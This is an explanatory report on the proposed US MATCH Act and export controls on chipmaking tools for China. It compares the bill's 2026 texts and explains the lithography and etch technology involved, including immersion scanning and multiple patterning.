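# Banning the sale of key chipmaking tools to whole countries: immersion lithography, cryogenic etch and the MATCH Act

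## Chipmaking tools and export controls: the background

Export controls require a company to get its government's permission, usually a licence, before it sends certain goods or know-how abroad. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan apply them to the machines that make computer chips, mainly to keep China from producing the most advanced chips. The MATCH Act is a bill that US legislators from both main parties introduced in spring 2026. For the machines that China finds hardest to replace, it would turn a system of licences and exceptions into a ban on sales to the whole country.

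The MATCH Act's first text, dated 2 April 2026, would prohibit selling or servicing "chokepoint" machines anywhere in China or another "country of concern", according to the Office of Sen. Ricketts (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor. It covered scanners for deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, which print fine circuit patterns, and cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes in a very cold wafer. Allied governments would have 150 days to show progress towards adopting matching rules before Washington extended its controls to their companies' machines. A later amendment removed the blanket ban on the etch tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. By 9 December 2026 the act was part of the negotiated text of the annual US defence bill, the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller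 tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

The sponsors justify the ban by what the chips can do. The Office of Rep. Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* cites weapons systems, intelligence platforms and critical infrastructure, as well as the Chinese company Huawei's rapid progress in AI chips. House co-sponsor Maggie Goodlander also spoke of "winning the AI race against China" in the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*.

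The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, had set out the military link in more detail in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Advanced chips fit enough computing power for autonomous weapons into a small space. In large numbers, they run supercomputers and AI models, which can sift intelligence or lower the skill needed to develop a cyberweapon. BIS also cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between commercial research and the armed forces.

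This reasoning applies most directly to advanced chips. The MATCH Act would also keep machines from factories that make only older chips, which the sponsors justify with a further argument. Ricketts's office writes that adversaries use front companies and subsidiaries to get around rules aimed at particular buyers.

### How a chip is made

A chip begins as a small area of a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. The lowest layers form transistors, the switches that do the computing, and the layers above wire them together.

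To make one layer, a deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or silicon. Another machine coats the film with resist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. A scanner then projects a pattern onto the resist, one small patch after another, and a developer washes part of the resist away. The remaining resist works as a stencil. An etch machine, usually using a plasma of reactive gas, etches the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. Inspection machines then look for defects and measure whether the lines have the right width and line up with the layer below. Between these steps the wafer needs cleaning, and some layers need heat treatment or a dose of other atoms to change how the silicon conducts. The wafer goes through these steps dozens of times, so a fab that lacks a good machine for one step cannot make up for it with excellent machines for the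 others.

BIS describes machines for one step in making DRAM, the working memory of computers. These machines etch holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, with openings narrower than 40 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). About 2,000 such openings would fit side by side across a human hair.

A handful of companies in three countries supply most of the advanced equipment:

| Step | What the machine does | Main suppliers outside China |
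|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Lays down a thin film | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Lithography | Prints the pattern in resist | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan); Tokyo Electron for coating and developing the resist |
| Etching | Removes film where the stencil leaves it bare | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks sizes and positions | KLA (US), Applied Materials |

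Supply is most concentrated in lithography, the step that prints patterns on the wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Only ASML and Nikon sell them for high-volume production of fine patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only ASML supplies, use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print finer features in a single exposure. China also has toolmakers, and the MATCH Act as introduced in the U.S. Congress names many of them, including NAURA, Piotech and the scanner maker SMEE.

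Five Chinese chipmakers recur in the debate, and the MATCH Act's first text singled out all of their fabs for tighter restrictions. SMIC is the country's leading foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Hua Hong, another foundry, works mostly on older generations of chips. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI processors and has ties to a group of fabs. YMTC makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. CXMT makes DRAM and leads China's efforts in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. The memory makers have money to spend on equipment. According to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, CXMT reportedly raised $8.6 billion in a Shanghai share offering in July 2026, and YMTC's parent applied for a $4.9 billion listing the following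 month.

### Control by country, by company and by use

A countrywide control restricts exports of a listed item to every buyer in a country. The US, for example, controls machines that etch through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that join stacked memory chips. The control covers machines that can cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. An exporter needs a licence to send one to any buyer in China, Macau or another country on the US list of arms-embargoed states. The thresholds describe only the machine, so the licence requirement does not depend on what the buyer's fab makes, although the chance of getting a licence may.

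An entity-based control applies to named companies. Exporters need a licence to send specified goods to foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List, which includes SMIC. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC through a South Korean subsidiary. The Congressional Research Service reports that the machines were worth about $126 million. An unlisted company faces fewer restrictions, even if it works closely with a listed one.

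An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for. Under US rules, an exporter needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that equipment will help a fab in China make "advanced-node" chips. For logic chips, which do the calculating, that means roughly the 16- and 14-nanometre generations and anything newer. (These labels rank generations of technology and no longer give the size of any part of the chip.) Flash memory counts as advanced if it has 128 layers or more, and DRAM if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or its density is above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

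Such a rule is hard for the seller to comply with. If a fab for older chips stands next to an advanced one and they are connected so that production can run across both, BIS treats them as a single facility. The seller then has to show that the fab receiving its machine takes no part in the advanced work.

ASML and Tokyo Electron build their machines outside the United States, so US controls also need a legal basis for covering foreign goods. The older basis is US content. A foreign product falls under US rules when controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, called the de minimis threshold, which for China was generally 25%. The other basis is the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology or software. In December 2024 BIS greatly expanded this rule for chip tools. Almost every modern tool contains chips, and US equipment is so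 common in chip fabs that BIS presumes any chip was made with at least one American machine. A single ordinary chip can therefore bring a foreign-built etcher under US jurisdiction. BIS then exempted exports from a group of allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, and left those sales to the allies' own licensing offices.

### The rules up to the end of 2026

The restriction on EUV is the oldest of the main restrictions. Under US pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship its EUV scanners to Chinese customers, according to *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters story reposted by XM.

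Before 2022, US policy worked mostly through the Entity List. BIS added Huawei to the list in 2019 and in 2020 extended the controls to foreign firms that used US equipment to make Huawei's chips. It restricted SMIC's access to technology for the 10-nanometre generation and below, and considered licence applications for older generations, such as 14 nanometres, case by case.

On 7 October 2022, BIS changed its approach and put controls on whole categories of technology for all of China. The rule covered certain advanced chips and the equipment essential to making them. It added the end-use control on advanced fabs and limited the help that American citizens and companies could give to advanced chip production in China. BIS extended the rule to Macau in January 2023. American toolmakers faced limits that their foreign competitors did not, and the US government pressed Japan and the Netherlands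 to adopt similar controls.

Japan issued its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect two months later, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* breaks down the 23 types of equipment they cover: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Japan requires an individual licence for exports to China, though the rules contain no explicit ban, and offers a simpler procedure for 42 other countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

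The Dutch government published its first regulation on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September, according to Bird & Bird's *Dutch national additional export control measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*. The regulation required ASML to have a licence to export its NXT:2000i immersion scanner and later models. It did not cover two slightly older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

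The United States closed part of that gap on its own in October 2023, when BIS widened its list of controlled equipment and cut the de minimis threshold for certain lithography machines to zero. This brought some ASML shipments under US licensing even though ASML builds the scanners in the Netherlands. From 7 September 2024 the Dutch government required its own licence to export the two models to any destination outside the EU, and ASML (2024) announced that it would apply to The Hague instead of Washington. The Government of the Netherlands (2024), in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, said that it would judge each application on its merits and that the measure was "not an export ban".

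The US rule of December 2024 is the most relevant to the MATCH Act because it made a distinction that the bill would remove. BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-built tools that depended on US technology, so it added two foreign direct product rules for chip tools. One covers specified advanced tools going to China, and the other covers a wider range of tools going to particular companies on the Entity List. BIS also added 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to that list. According to the Congressional Research Service, the strictest parts of the package apply to only 16 named entities.

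At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved several kinds of equipment out of the category that needs a licence for the whole of China. These included "less-advanced" DUV scanners and some machines for etching deep, narrow features. BIS accepted that these tools help to make advanced chips, but because fabs also use them for older chips, it concluded that they "do not warrant nationwide license requirements or a presumption of denial". (Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the exporter shows good reason to grant it.) Sales of these tools would depend on who the buyer was and what it made. BIS conceded in the same rule that finely adjusted controls tend to be more complex than broad ones, a drawback that supporters of a countrywide ban also stress.

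The changes of 2025 and 2026 did not all go in the same direction. On 1 April 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its licence list. The Government of the Netherlands (2025) said in *Klever* that this covered only a very limited number of technologies. Japan's additions to its own list in 2025 included lithography equipment. BIS put 65 more Chinese entities on the Entity List in March and September, some of them for supplying controlled chip tools to SMIC. It also withdrew a standing authorisation that had let Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers, bring US equipment into their Chinese fabs without a licence for each shipment. The authorisation ended on 31 December 2025.

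BIS then tried to deal with subsidiaries. The affiliates rule, which it published on 30 September 2025, would automatically extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed ones. About six weeks later BIS suspended the rule for a year. In return China suspended a new export control regime that would have required foreign buyers to disclose how they used Chinese materials. In November 2026 a BIS notice, Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates (2026), prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. So at the end of 2026 the restrictions on a listed company still do not apply to a subsidiary that BIS has not listed by name, although another control may apply to the sale. The episode helps to explain why some legislators want the rules in statute. BIS can suspend its own regulation as part of a trade deal, but it could suspend a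 ban passed by Congress only if the law allowed it.

The newest US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly covers remote access to advanced chips in data centres, their export through third countries, and their design and fabrication, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What a Chinese factory could still buy in late 2026

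Chinese fabs cannot buy EUV scanners. Immersion scanners from the NXT:1970i upwards need a Dutch licence, and ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect deliveries of the NXT:2000 series from 2024. The Dutch government can still approve the 1970i and 1980i case by case. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government also allows ASML to export older lines of DUV machines.

For deposition, etching and most other steps, the equipment a fab can buy depends on who owns the fab and what it makes. A fab that makes only older chips, and whose owner is not on the Entity List, can buy a wide range of foreign equipment, including US tools that BIS knows are useful for advanced chips but has left out of its countrywide controls. To sell the same fab a machine on the countrywide list, the supplier must apply for a licence, and BIS may consider the application case by case when no advanced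 production or other restriction is involved.

BIS has not put CXMT on the Entity List, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the company can buy US chipmaking equipment despite its role in China's high-bandwidth memory programme. The end-use control still applies to any CXMT production line that makes advanced-node DRAM. The 2022 definition of advanced-node DRAM covered chips with line spacing of 18 nanometres or less, and CXMT reportedly recalculated its chips' features so that they fell outside it. BIS switched to cell area and memory density in December 2024 because manufacturers could pack in more memory without meeting the old definition.

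Companies on the Entity List can buy much less equipment, though some still have limited access. XMC, a listed affiliate of YMTC, benefits from an exception for fabs that do not currently make advanced chips. Its suppliers can ship some less sensitive equipment without a licence if they notify BIS 45 days ahead, report each installation and confirm every year that the machine is not making advanced chips. Foreign-owned fabs in China also have to seek approval for equipment. In October 2026 Reuters reported that SK Hynix wanted BIS to approve equipment for expanding a Chinese plant, as a condition of its investment in a memory factory in the United States.

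The market may be somewhat less open than the published rules suggest. BIS can tell an individual supplier by letter that a sale needs a licence, and it does not have to publish the letter. It reportedly sent such letters to three makers of chip design software in May 2025. China also limits purchases of foreign equipment by requiring companies that build or expand fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

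Even so, the trade is large. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025, according to customs data compiled by the Congressional Research Service, as imports from Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Malaysia and other countries grew. Direct US exports to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025. The US figures exclude American companies' shipments from plants in third countries, so the drop overstates how far those companies have withdrawn from the Chinese market.

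## Writing the ban: what the proposed law covers

The MATCH Act combines two bans. Under the first, a countrywide control, officials would normally refuse any sale of a listed machine to a buyer in China or another country of concern, except to factories that foreign companies already run there. The second would cut off particular factories, mainly those making advanced chips, from almost all equipment that contains American parts or depends on American technology. The countrywide control would cover a list of machines, and officials could add others that meet a test. Legislators have rewritten both the list and the test since March 2026, so a claim about the MATCH Act may be true of only some versions of the text.

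### Four texts compared

Rep. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House bill, H.R. 8170, in early April. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), has a drafting date of 27 March. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April as S. 4281. Republicans Pete Ricketts and James Risch sponsored it with Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer.

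A week later Baumgartner replaced his own bill with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Such an amendment replaces everything after a bill's opening words but keeps the bill's number. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took it up on 22 April and approved the bill 36 to 8.

The newest text is in the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which House Republicans released on 8 December. The table's December entries come from a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap, published in Busan Ilbo as *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). A dash marks a point that the report does not cover.

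| | House draft, 27 March | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April | House defence bill, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools named | All DUV immersion scanners; cryogenic etch; through-silicon-via deposition and etch; cobalt deposition | The same four types | None by name; control numbers 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993.f.1 (without one condition) | DUV immersion scanners, hybrid bonding and thermocompression bonding tools, among others |
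| Licensing policy | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | – |
| Countries | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and others that the State Department designates | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | As in the March draft, without Cuba | China and other countries of concern |
| Deadline | 150 days for US rules and for allies | 150 days for both | 240 days for both | 150 days for US rules |
| Waiver | One extension of up to 90 days | One extension of up to 90 days | One extension of up to 60 days | – |
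| Servicing of listed tools | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed, no fixed policy | – |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years | – |

The change in licensing policy matters most in unusual cases. A policy of denial would require officials to refuse every application, while the April substitute would let them approve one if the exporter gave a good enough reason. For example, a South Korean company's new plant in China would fall outside the exemption for existing foreign-owned factories, but a license would still be possible under the substitute.

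The longer deadline gives allied governments more time to change their own rules, but it also gives Chinese buyers more time to stock up. With the waiver, the March draft allowed at most 240 days before the United States extended its controls to allied companies' machines. The April substitute allows up to 300. Under both texts, officials who use the waiver must certify that the delay serves national security despite the risk of stockpiling, and they must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. If the president signed a law on 31 December 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 28 August.

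The five-year expiry appears in both spring House texts but not in the Senate bill. Once the act expired, BIS would no longer have to keep the controls. The administration of the day could probably still choose to keep them, because a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, already gives BIS general authority over exports.

The texts also differ in which Chinese companies they name as a danger. The March draft's opening findings list five chipmakers and ten companies that make or supply chipmaking equipment. The Senate bill lists only the five chipmakers and adds a finding that a diplomatic agreement, with "positive incentives" for allies, is the best way to align the rules. The April substitute's findings name no companies.

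### What the list of machines covers

The March draft builds its list in three ways. First, it names four types of tool: immersion scanners, cryogenic etchers, machines that make through-silicon vias for stacked chips, and machines that deposit cobalt, a metal chipmakers use in some of the narrowest wires and contacts. Second, it includes everything under three control numbers in the Export Administration Regulations, the BIS rulebook, unless officials decide that an item does not belong. Third, it covers all chipmaking equipment, materials and software that already need a licence for "any destination in a country of concern".

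Read literally, the last of these clauses would cover nearly every chipmaking machine and make the rest of the list unnecessary. US rules already require a licence to send almost any goods to North Korea or Cuba, and both are countries of concern in the March draft. The drafters presumably meant items that need a licence for the whole of a country such as China. The April substitute narrows the clause to items that already face a presumption of denial from the United States or an allied supplier, and drops the reference to materials. It keeps the words "any destination", so BIS would still have to decide what they mean.

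The substitute's list looks much shorter because it consists mostly of control numbers. The 3 in these numbers stands for electronics and the B for production and test equipment. The remaining digits identify the entry, and a 9 as the first of them usually marks goods that the United States controls on its own rather than as part of an international list.

- 3B001 covers the more advanced machines for making chips, including scanners, etchers and deposition equipment. They already need a US licence for any buyer in China.
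- 3B002 covers certain test and inspection equipment.
- 3B993 covers the less advanced machines that BIS separated from the countrywide controls in December 2024. Paragraph f.1 is the part about scanners.

Two measurements decide where a scanner falls. One is the smallest feature that it can print, which the regulations estimate with a formula:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

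The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Water between the lens and the wafer raises it to about 1.35, compared with 0.93 for the best "dry" scanners that use the same 193-nanometre light. The formula gives about 36 nanometres for the immersion scanner and 52 for the dry one. The regulations set the limit at 45 nanometres, which separates the two kinds of scanner even though water is not a term in the formula.

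The other measurement is overlay, a scanner's error in lining up one layer on another. Scanners that pass the 45-nanometre test and have an overlay of 2.4 nanometres or less fall under 3B001. That group includes ASML's NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i and all its newer immersion models. Immersion scanners with a larger error, such as the older NXT:1965Ci, fall under 3B993.f.1.

The April substitute refers to 3B993.f.1 but requires officials to ignore sub-paragraph b.2, which contains the overlay condition. The ban therefore covers every scanner that passes the 45-nanometre test, no matter how accurately it aligns layers. The substitute never uses the word "immersion", but its scanner ban is as wide as the March draft's, which covered all immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Dry scanners stay outside both lists unless officials add them.

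The rewriting made a larger difference for the other named tools. Through-silicon-via etchers that meet the existing thresholds for speed and depth stay on the list because they are in 3B001, as do several kinds of cobalt deposition machine. Slower or simpler models drop off it. Coverage of cryogenic etchers shrinks more, because the substitute has no entry for the technique and takes only the scanners from 3B993, leaving out the deep-etch machines that BIS had moved there. A cryogenic etcher would remain on the list only if it met some other description in 3B001, or if officials added it under the chokepoint test.

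The substitute is stricter than the March draft in one respect. Under the March draft, officials could remove an item in any of the three control numbers by deciding that it was not a chokepoint. The substitute makes its control numbers a minimum and fixes their wording as of 1 January 2026, so BIS could not shorten the list by rewriting its own regulations, as it did in December 2024.

### The chokepoint test

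Officials at the Commerce and State departments would also review the market each year and identify machines and components beyond the fixed list. An item would qualify only if the United States can bring it under its export rules and no country of concern already makes it in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's.

The condition about US rules excludes very few complete machines. All the spring texts count a foreign machine if it contains any controlled American parts or a chip presumably made with American technology. Whether the ban covers a machine therefore depends on the comparison with Chinese products, which leaves three choices open.

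**What counts as comparable.** The House texts do not define "comparable". The April substitute requires officials to work out a method for judging it as part of their first review, due within 90 days. The Senate bill defines a Chinese tool as comparable if makers of advanced chips outside the countries of concern, when choosing equipment for high-volume production, would prefer it to the market leader's tool or be indifferent between the two. Officials are to consider cost, throughput, reliability, precision and "any other relevant factors".

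This standard is hard to meet. A Chinese etcher might work well in a factory for car chips but perform worse than foreign tools in every comparison at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. It would then count as inferior, and the foreign tool would stay on the banned list even for the car-chip factory. Officials would also struggle to find evidence, since a chipmaker that has never run a Chinese machine in production cannot easily say how reliable it is. And if foreign chipmakers avoid Chinese tools for political reasons, the open-ended "other relevant factors" could lead officials to conclude that they are not indifferent, however good the tools become.

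In June Baumgartner proposed adding a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the House defence bill. Its review clause compares Chinese products with those "sold by the United States and allied supplier countries" instead of those of the global market leader. That could make the test easier to meet, because a Chinese machine might pass by matching an older or weaker allied product even if it fell well short of the best-selling one. The change also fixes a problem in the earlier wording, under which officials would have had to compare a Chinese company's product with itself if that company became the market leader for some tool.

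The 75% threshold mentioned in some press accounts comes from the Senate bill and appears in neither of the spring House texts. The Senate sponsors replaced "high volume" with "sufficient volumes", defined as enough to meet 75% of current demand from all countries of concern. If fabs in those countries bought 400 etchers of some type a year, China would have to produce 300 of comparable quality before foreign versions were exempt from the ban. The threshold measures Chinese production, not a foreign company's market share or the share of American parts in a machine.

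One argument for a threshold this high is that a country that can make only half the machines it needs still depends on imports, so a ban would hold back the other half of its factories. Foreign suppliers could answer that a ban is most likely to backfire in such a market, because Chinese companies already know how to make the tool and would gain the remaining customers. The House wording does not settle the dispute, since it would let officials choose a figure or decide without one.

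Under the March draft and the Senate bill, whether a tool counts as a chokepoint depends on Chinese production "as of the date of the enactment". A tool that was a chokepoint when the law passed would remain one, even if a Chinese competitor caught up two years later. Chinese toolmakers therefore couldn't bring a foreign rival back into their home market by matching its product, but foreign companies could keep losing sales after the ban had stopped holding China back. The April substitute drops the date from the test, so each annual review could take account of new Chinese products. Officials could then remove items they had added earlier, but not immersion scanners or the other items on the fixed list.

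Companies would have little chance of challenging these judgements in court. Both spring House texts apply a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts export control decisions from most judicial review and from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules. The April substitute does give companies a confidential channel for sending information to the reviewers.

### Applying the test to a wafer holder

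The April substitute requires officials to consider several components, including electrostatic chucks, the light sources of deep ultraviolet scanners, certain lasers and optics, and some of the electronics that supply radio-frequency power. The chuck shows how much the open choices matter.

An electrostatic chuck is the plate that holds a wafer inside an etching or deposition machine. Electrodes in its ceramic surface attract the wafer and keep it flat without clamps. Helium flows through the gap between the wafer and the chuck and carries heat away, while heaters or cooling channels keep the temperature even. A difference of a few degrees between the centre and the edge can change how fast the plasma etches, so a poor chuck can spoil the outer chips on a wafer. The chuck's surface wears out, and fabs have to replace or refurbish it.

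Officials would first have to establish that the United States can control the part. The chips inside a whole etcher bring it under US rules, but chucks are mostly ceramic and metal, and Japanese companies such as TOTO and Kyocera make them. If a chuck contained no chips or American parts, BIS would need another link to the United States, such as American technology in the plant that made it.

Officials would next have to decide what counts as a single product. Simple chucks serve ordinary etchers for older chips, while difficult ones have to work at very low temperatures or under very powerful plasma. Suppose Chinese companies could supply 80% of demand for simple chucks and 20% of demand for difficult ones, all of comparable quality, and fabs bought equal numbers of each. China would then meet 50% of total demand. Under the Senate's threshold, officials who treated all chucks as one product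 would ban them all, including the simple ones that China can mostly make itself. If they treated the two kinds as separate products, they would ban only the difficult ones.

Treating all chucks as one product could also cause the opposite mistake, leaving even the difficult ones off the list. This would happen if simple chucks made up 95% of purchases, because Chinese production would then cover 77% of the total.

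The Senate's definition of "comparable" fits complete machines better than parts because it depends on which tool a chipmaker would select for its production line. The company that builds an etcher, not the chipmaker that buys it, usually decides which chuck it contains. To apply the definition to components, officials would have to ask toolmakers, or ask fabs about spare parts, and the two groups might give different answers.

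Once officials have reached a view, the April substitute makes it easier to put a component on the list than to leave it off. For any component on the review list that they do not name as a chokepoint, they must explain their method to Congress and certify that the US government has no information indicating that the part qualifies. An official could find it hard to sign such a statement if even one intelligence report pointed the other way. (The substitute attaches this duty to the wrong paragraph by a slip in numbering, and the June amendment corrects the reference.)

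If officials listed the chuck, the ban would mainly affect chip factories that need spares. Chinese toolmakers would lose access either way, because the spring texts include their plants among the facilities barred from receiving any covered goods.

### Progress in Congress up to 9 December

Few stand-alone bills get a vote, so the sponsors turned to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June by 18 votes to 9. Baumgartner's amendment to the House version is dated 16 June. It kept the April version's 240-day deadline, presumption of denial and five-year expiry. It also required officials to consult allies when drawing up the list, and let officials keep their certifications to Congress confidential. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July.

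The Senate's bill then also seemed likely to include the act. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the bill's managers would add the act to their package of amendments, along with two bills on AI chips. The conservative think tank American Compass published a letter urging congressional leaders to keep all three measures in the final law.

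On 8 December the chambers released separate texts. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the House text contains the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the measure was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several important tools that companies can now sell to China. Baumgartner said that it would keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment" out of China. This describes the bill loosely at best, because China already cannot buy EUV scanners, and the scanners that the spring texts add are mainly older immersion models.

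The softened December text is still stricter than the April substitute on some points. According to Busan Ilbo, it brings back the 150-day deadline for US rules and again names immersion scanners. It also names two kinds of machine that none of the spring texts mention. Thermocompression bonders use heat and pressure to join stacked chips through tiny metal bumps. Hybrid bonders join the copper contacts of two chips directly, without bumps, so the connections can sit closer together. Makers of high-bandwidth memory need bonding machines to stack their DRAM, which suggests that the drafters had AI processors in mind. The list of named tools has shifted away from etching and deposition and towards the assembly of finished chips.

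The contents of the Senate text are less clear. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described it as negotiated language based on the committee's June bill and the version that the House passed in July, but did not mention the chip measures. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had cast doubt on the act's place in the defence bill, calling the act too broad and saying that it needed changes first. The earlier reports about the managers' package therefore do not establish that the act survived in the Senate's December text.

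By the morning of 9 December the compromise on the whole defence bill appeared to have collapsed. Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that the release of rival versions was unprecedented and that there was no clear way to reconcile them. The House could still vote on its text that week, but the Senate would have to pass the same text and the president sign it. If that does not happen before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, H.R. 8170 and S. 4281 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the MATCH Act.

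## DUV immersion lithography: why it is on the list

Every published version of the MATCH Act covers immersion scanners, either by name or through control numbers. These scanners are the best lithography machines that Chinese fabs can still buy. A fab willing to repeat enough steps can use them to print patterns that TSMC now prints with EUV. They also print ordinary chips for cars, routers and televisions, which makes it hard to decide how many models to ban.

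### How water sharpens the image

An immersion scanner gets its 193-nanometre light from an argon fluoride laser. The light shines through a mask, a glass plate that carries the pattern for one layer at four times its final size, and a column of lenses shrinks the image onto the resist. The scanner exposes the wafer one patch at a time, about a hundred patches in all, and a machine that handles 275 wafers an hour finishes each wafer in 13 seconds. A nozzle keeps the film of water in place under the last lens as the wafer moves.

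The water helps because of what fine patterns do to light. A set of closely spaced lines on the mask splits the light into several beams that leave at different angles, and the closer the lines, the wider the angles. The lens has to bring at least two neighbouring beams together on the wafer to recreate the lines. If it catches only one, the resist receives an even glow with no pattern in it. The steepest angle that the lens can manage, together with the material below it, sets the numerical aperture:

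numerical aperture = refractive index × sine of the steepest angle

Air has a refractive index of 1, so a dry scanner cannot reach an aperture of 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, so light arriving at 70 degrees gives an aperture of 1.44 × sin 70°, or 1.35. With an air gap, the rays that carry the finest detail would reflect back into the glass and never reach the wafer.

The resolution formula in the US regulations is a special case of one that engineers use for the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next:

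half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The factor k1 depends on the mask, the resist and the direction of the light, but for a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25 because the two beams must both fit through the lens. Lines that repeat at a distance *p* separate neighbouring beams by wavelength ÷ *p*, measured on the same scale as the numerical aperture. Beams can be separated by at most twice the aperture, with one at each edge of the lens. The smallest possible *p* is therefore wavelength ÷ (2 × aperture), and half of that is 0.25 × wavelength ÷ aperture. So the regulations' figures of 52 nanometres for the best dry scanners and 36 for immersion are theoretical limits for a single exposure.

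Fabs cannot quite work at the theoretical limit. An engineer with decades in the chip industry, writing as Lithos Graphien in *Litho World & Commerce* (2023), puts the lowest usable k1 for an immersion scanner at 0.27, which gives a half-pitch of about 38 nanometres. Flaherty, in *ASML sees export controls on latest DUV lithography equipment*, also gives 38 nanometres for ASML's NXT:2000i. Nikon advertises a dry scanner with an aperture of 0.92 for patterns down to 65 nanometres, so the gap between immersion and dry scanners is wider in manufacturers' catalogues than in theory. For an EUV scanner with an aperture of 0.33, the formula gives a limit of about 10 nanometres.

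### Printing finer than the limit

At a half-pitch of 38 nanometres, lines repeat every 76 nanometres. In a 7-nanometre-class chip, the tightest wires repeat about every 40 nanometres, and the fins, thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, repeat about every 30. The tightest wires in a 5-nanometre-class chip also repeat about every 30 nanometres. No immersion scanner can print any of these patterns in one exposure, so fabs build them up from coarser ones.

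One method splits the layer between two masks. The fab prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer with fresh resist, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Each pattern repeats every 76 nanometres, and together they form one that repeats every 38 nanometres.

The other method doubles the lines with only one exposure. The fab prints a set of temporary ridges and coats them with a thin, even film. It etches the film away from the flat surfaces but leaves it on both sides of each ridge, then dissolves the ridges. Two thin walls remain where there was one ridge, and they act as the stencil for the final etch. If the fab uses these walls as the ridges for a second round, it gets four lines for each ridge it printed, and the pattern repeats every 19 nanometres.

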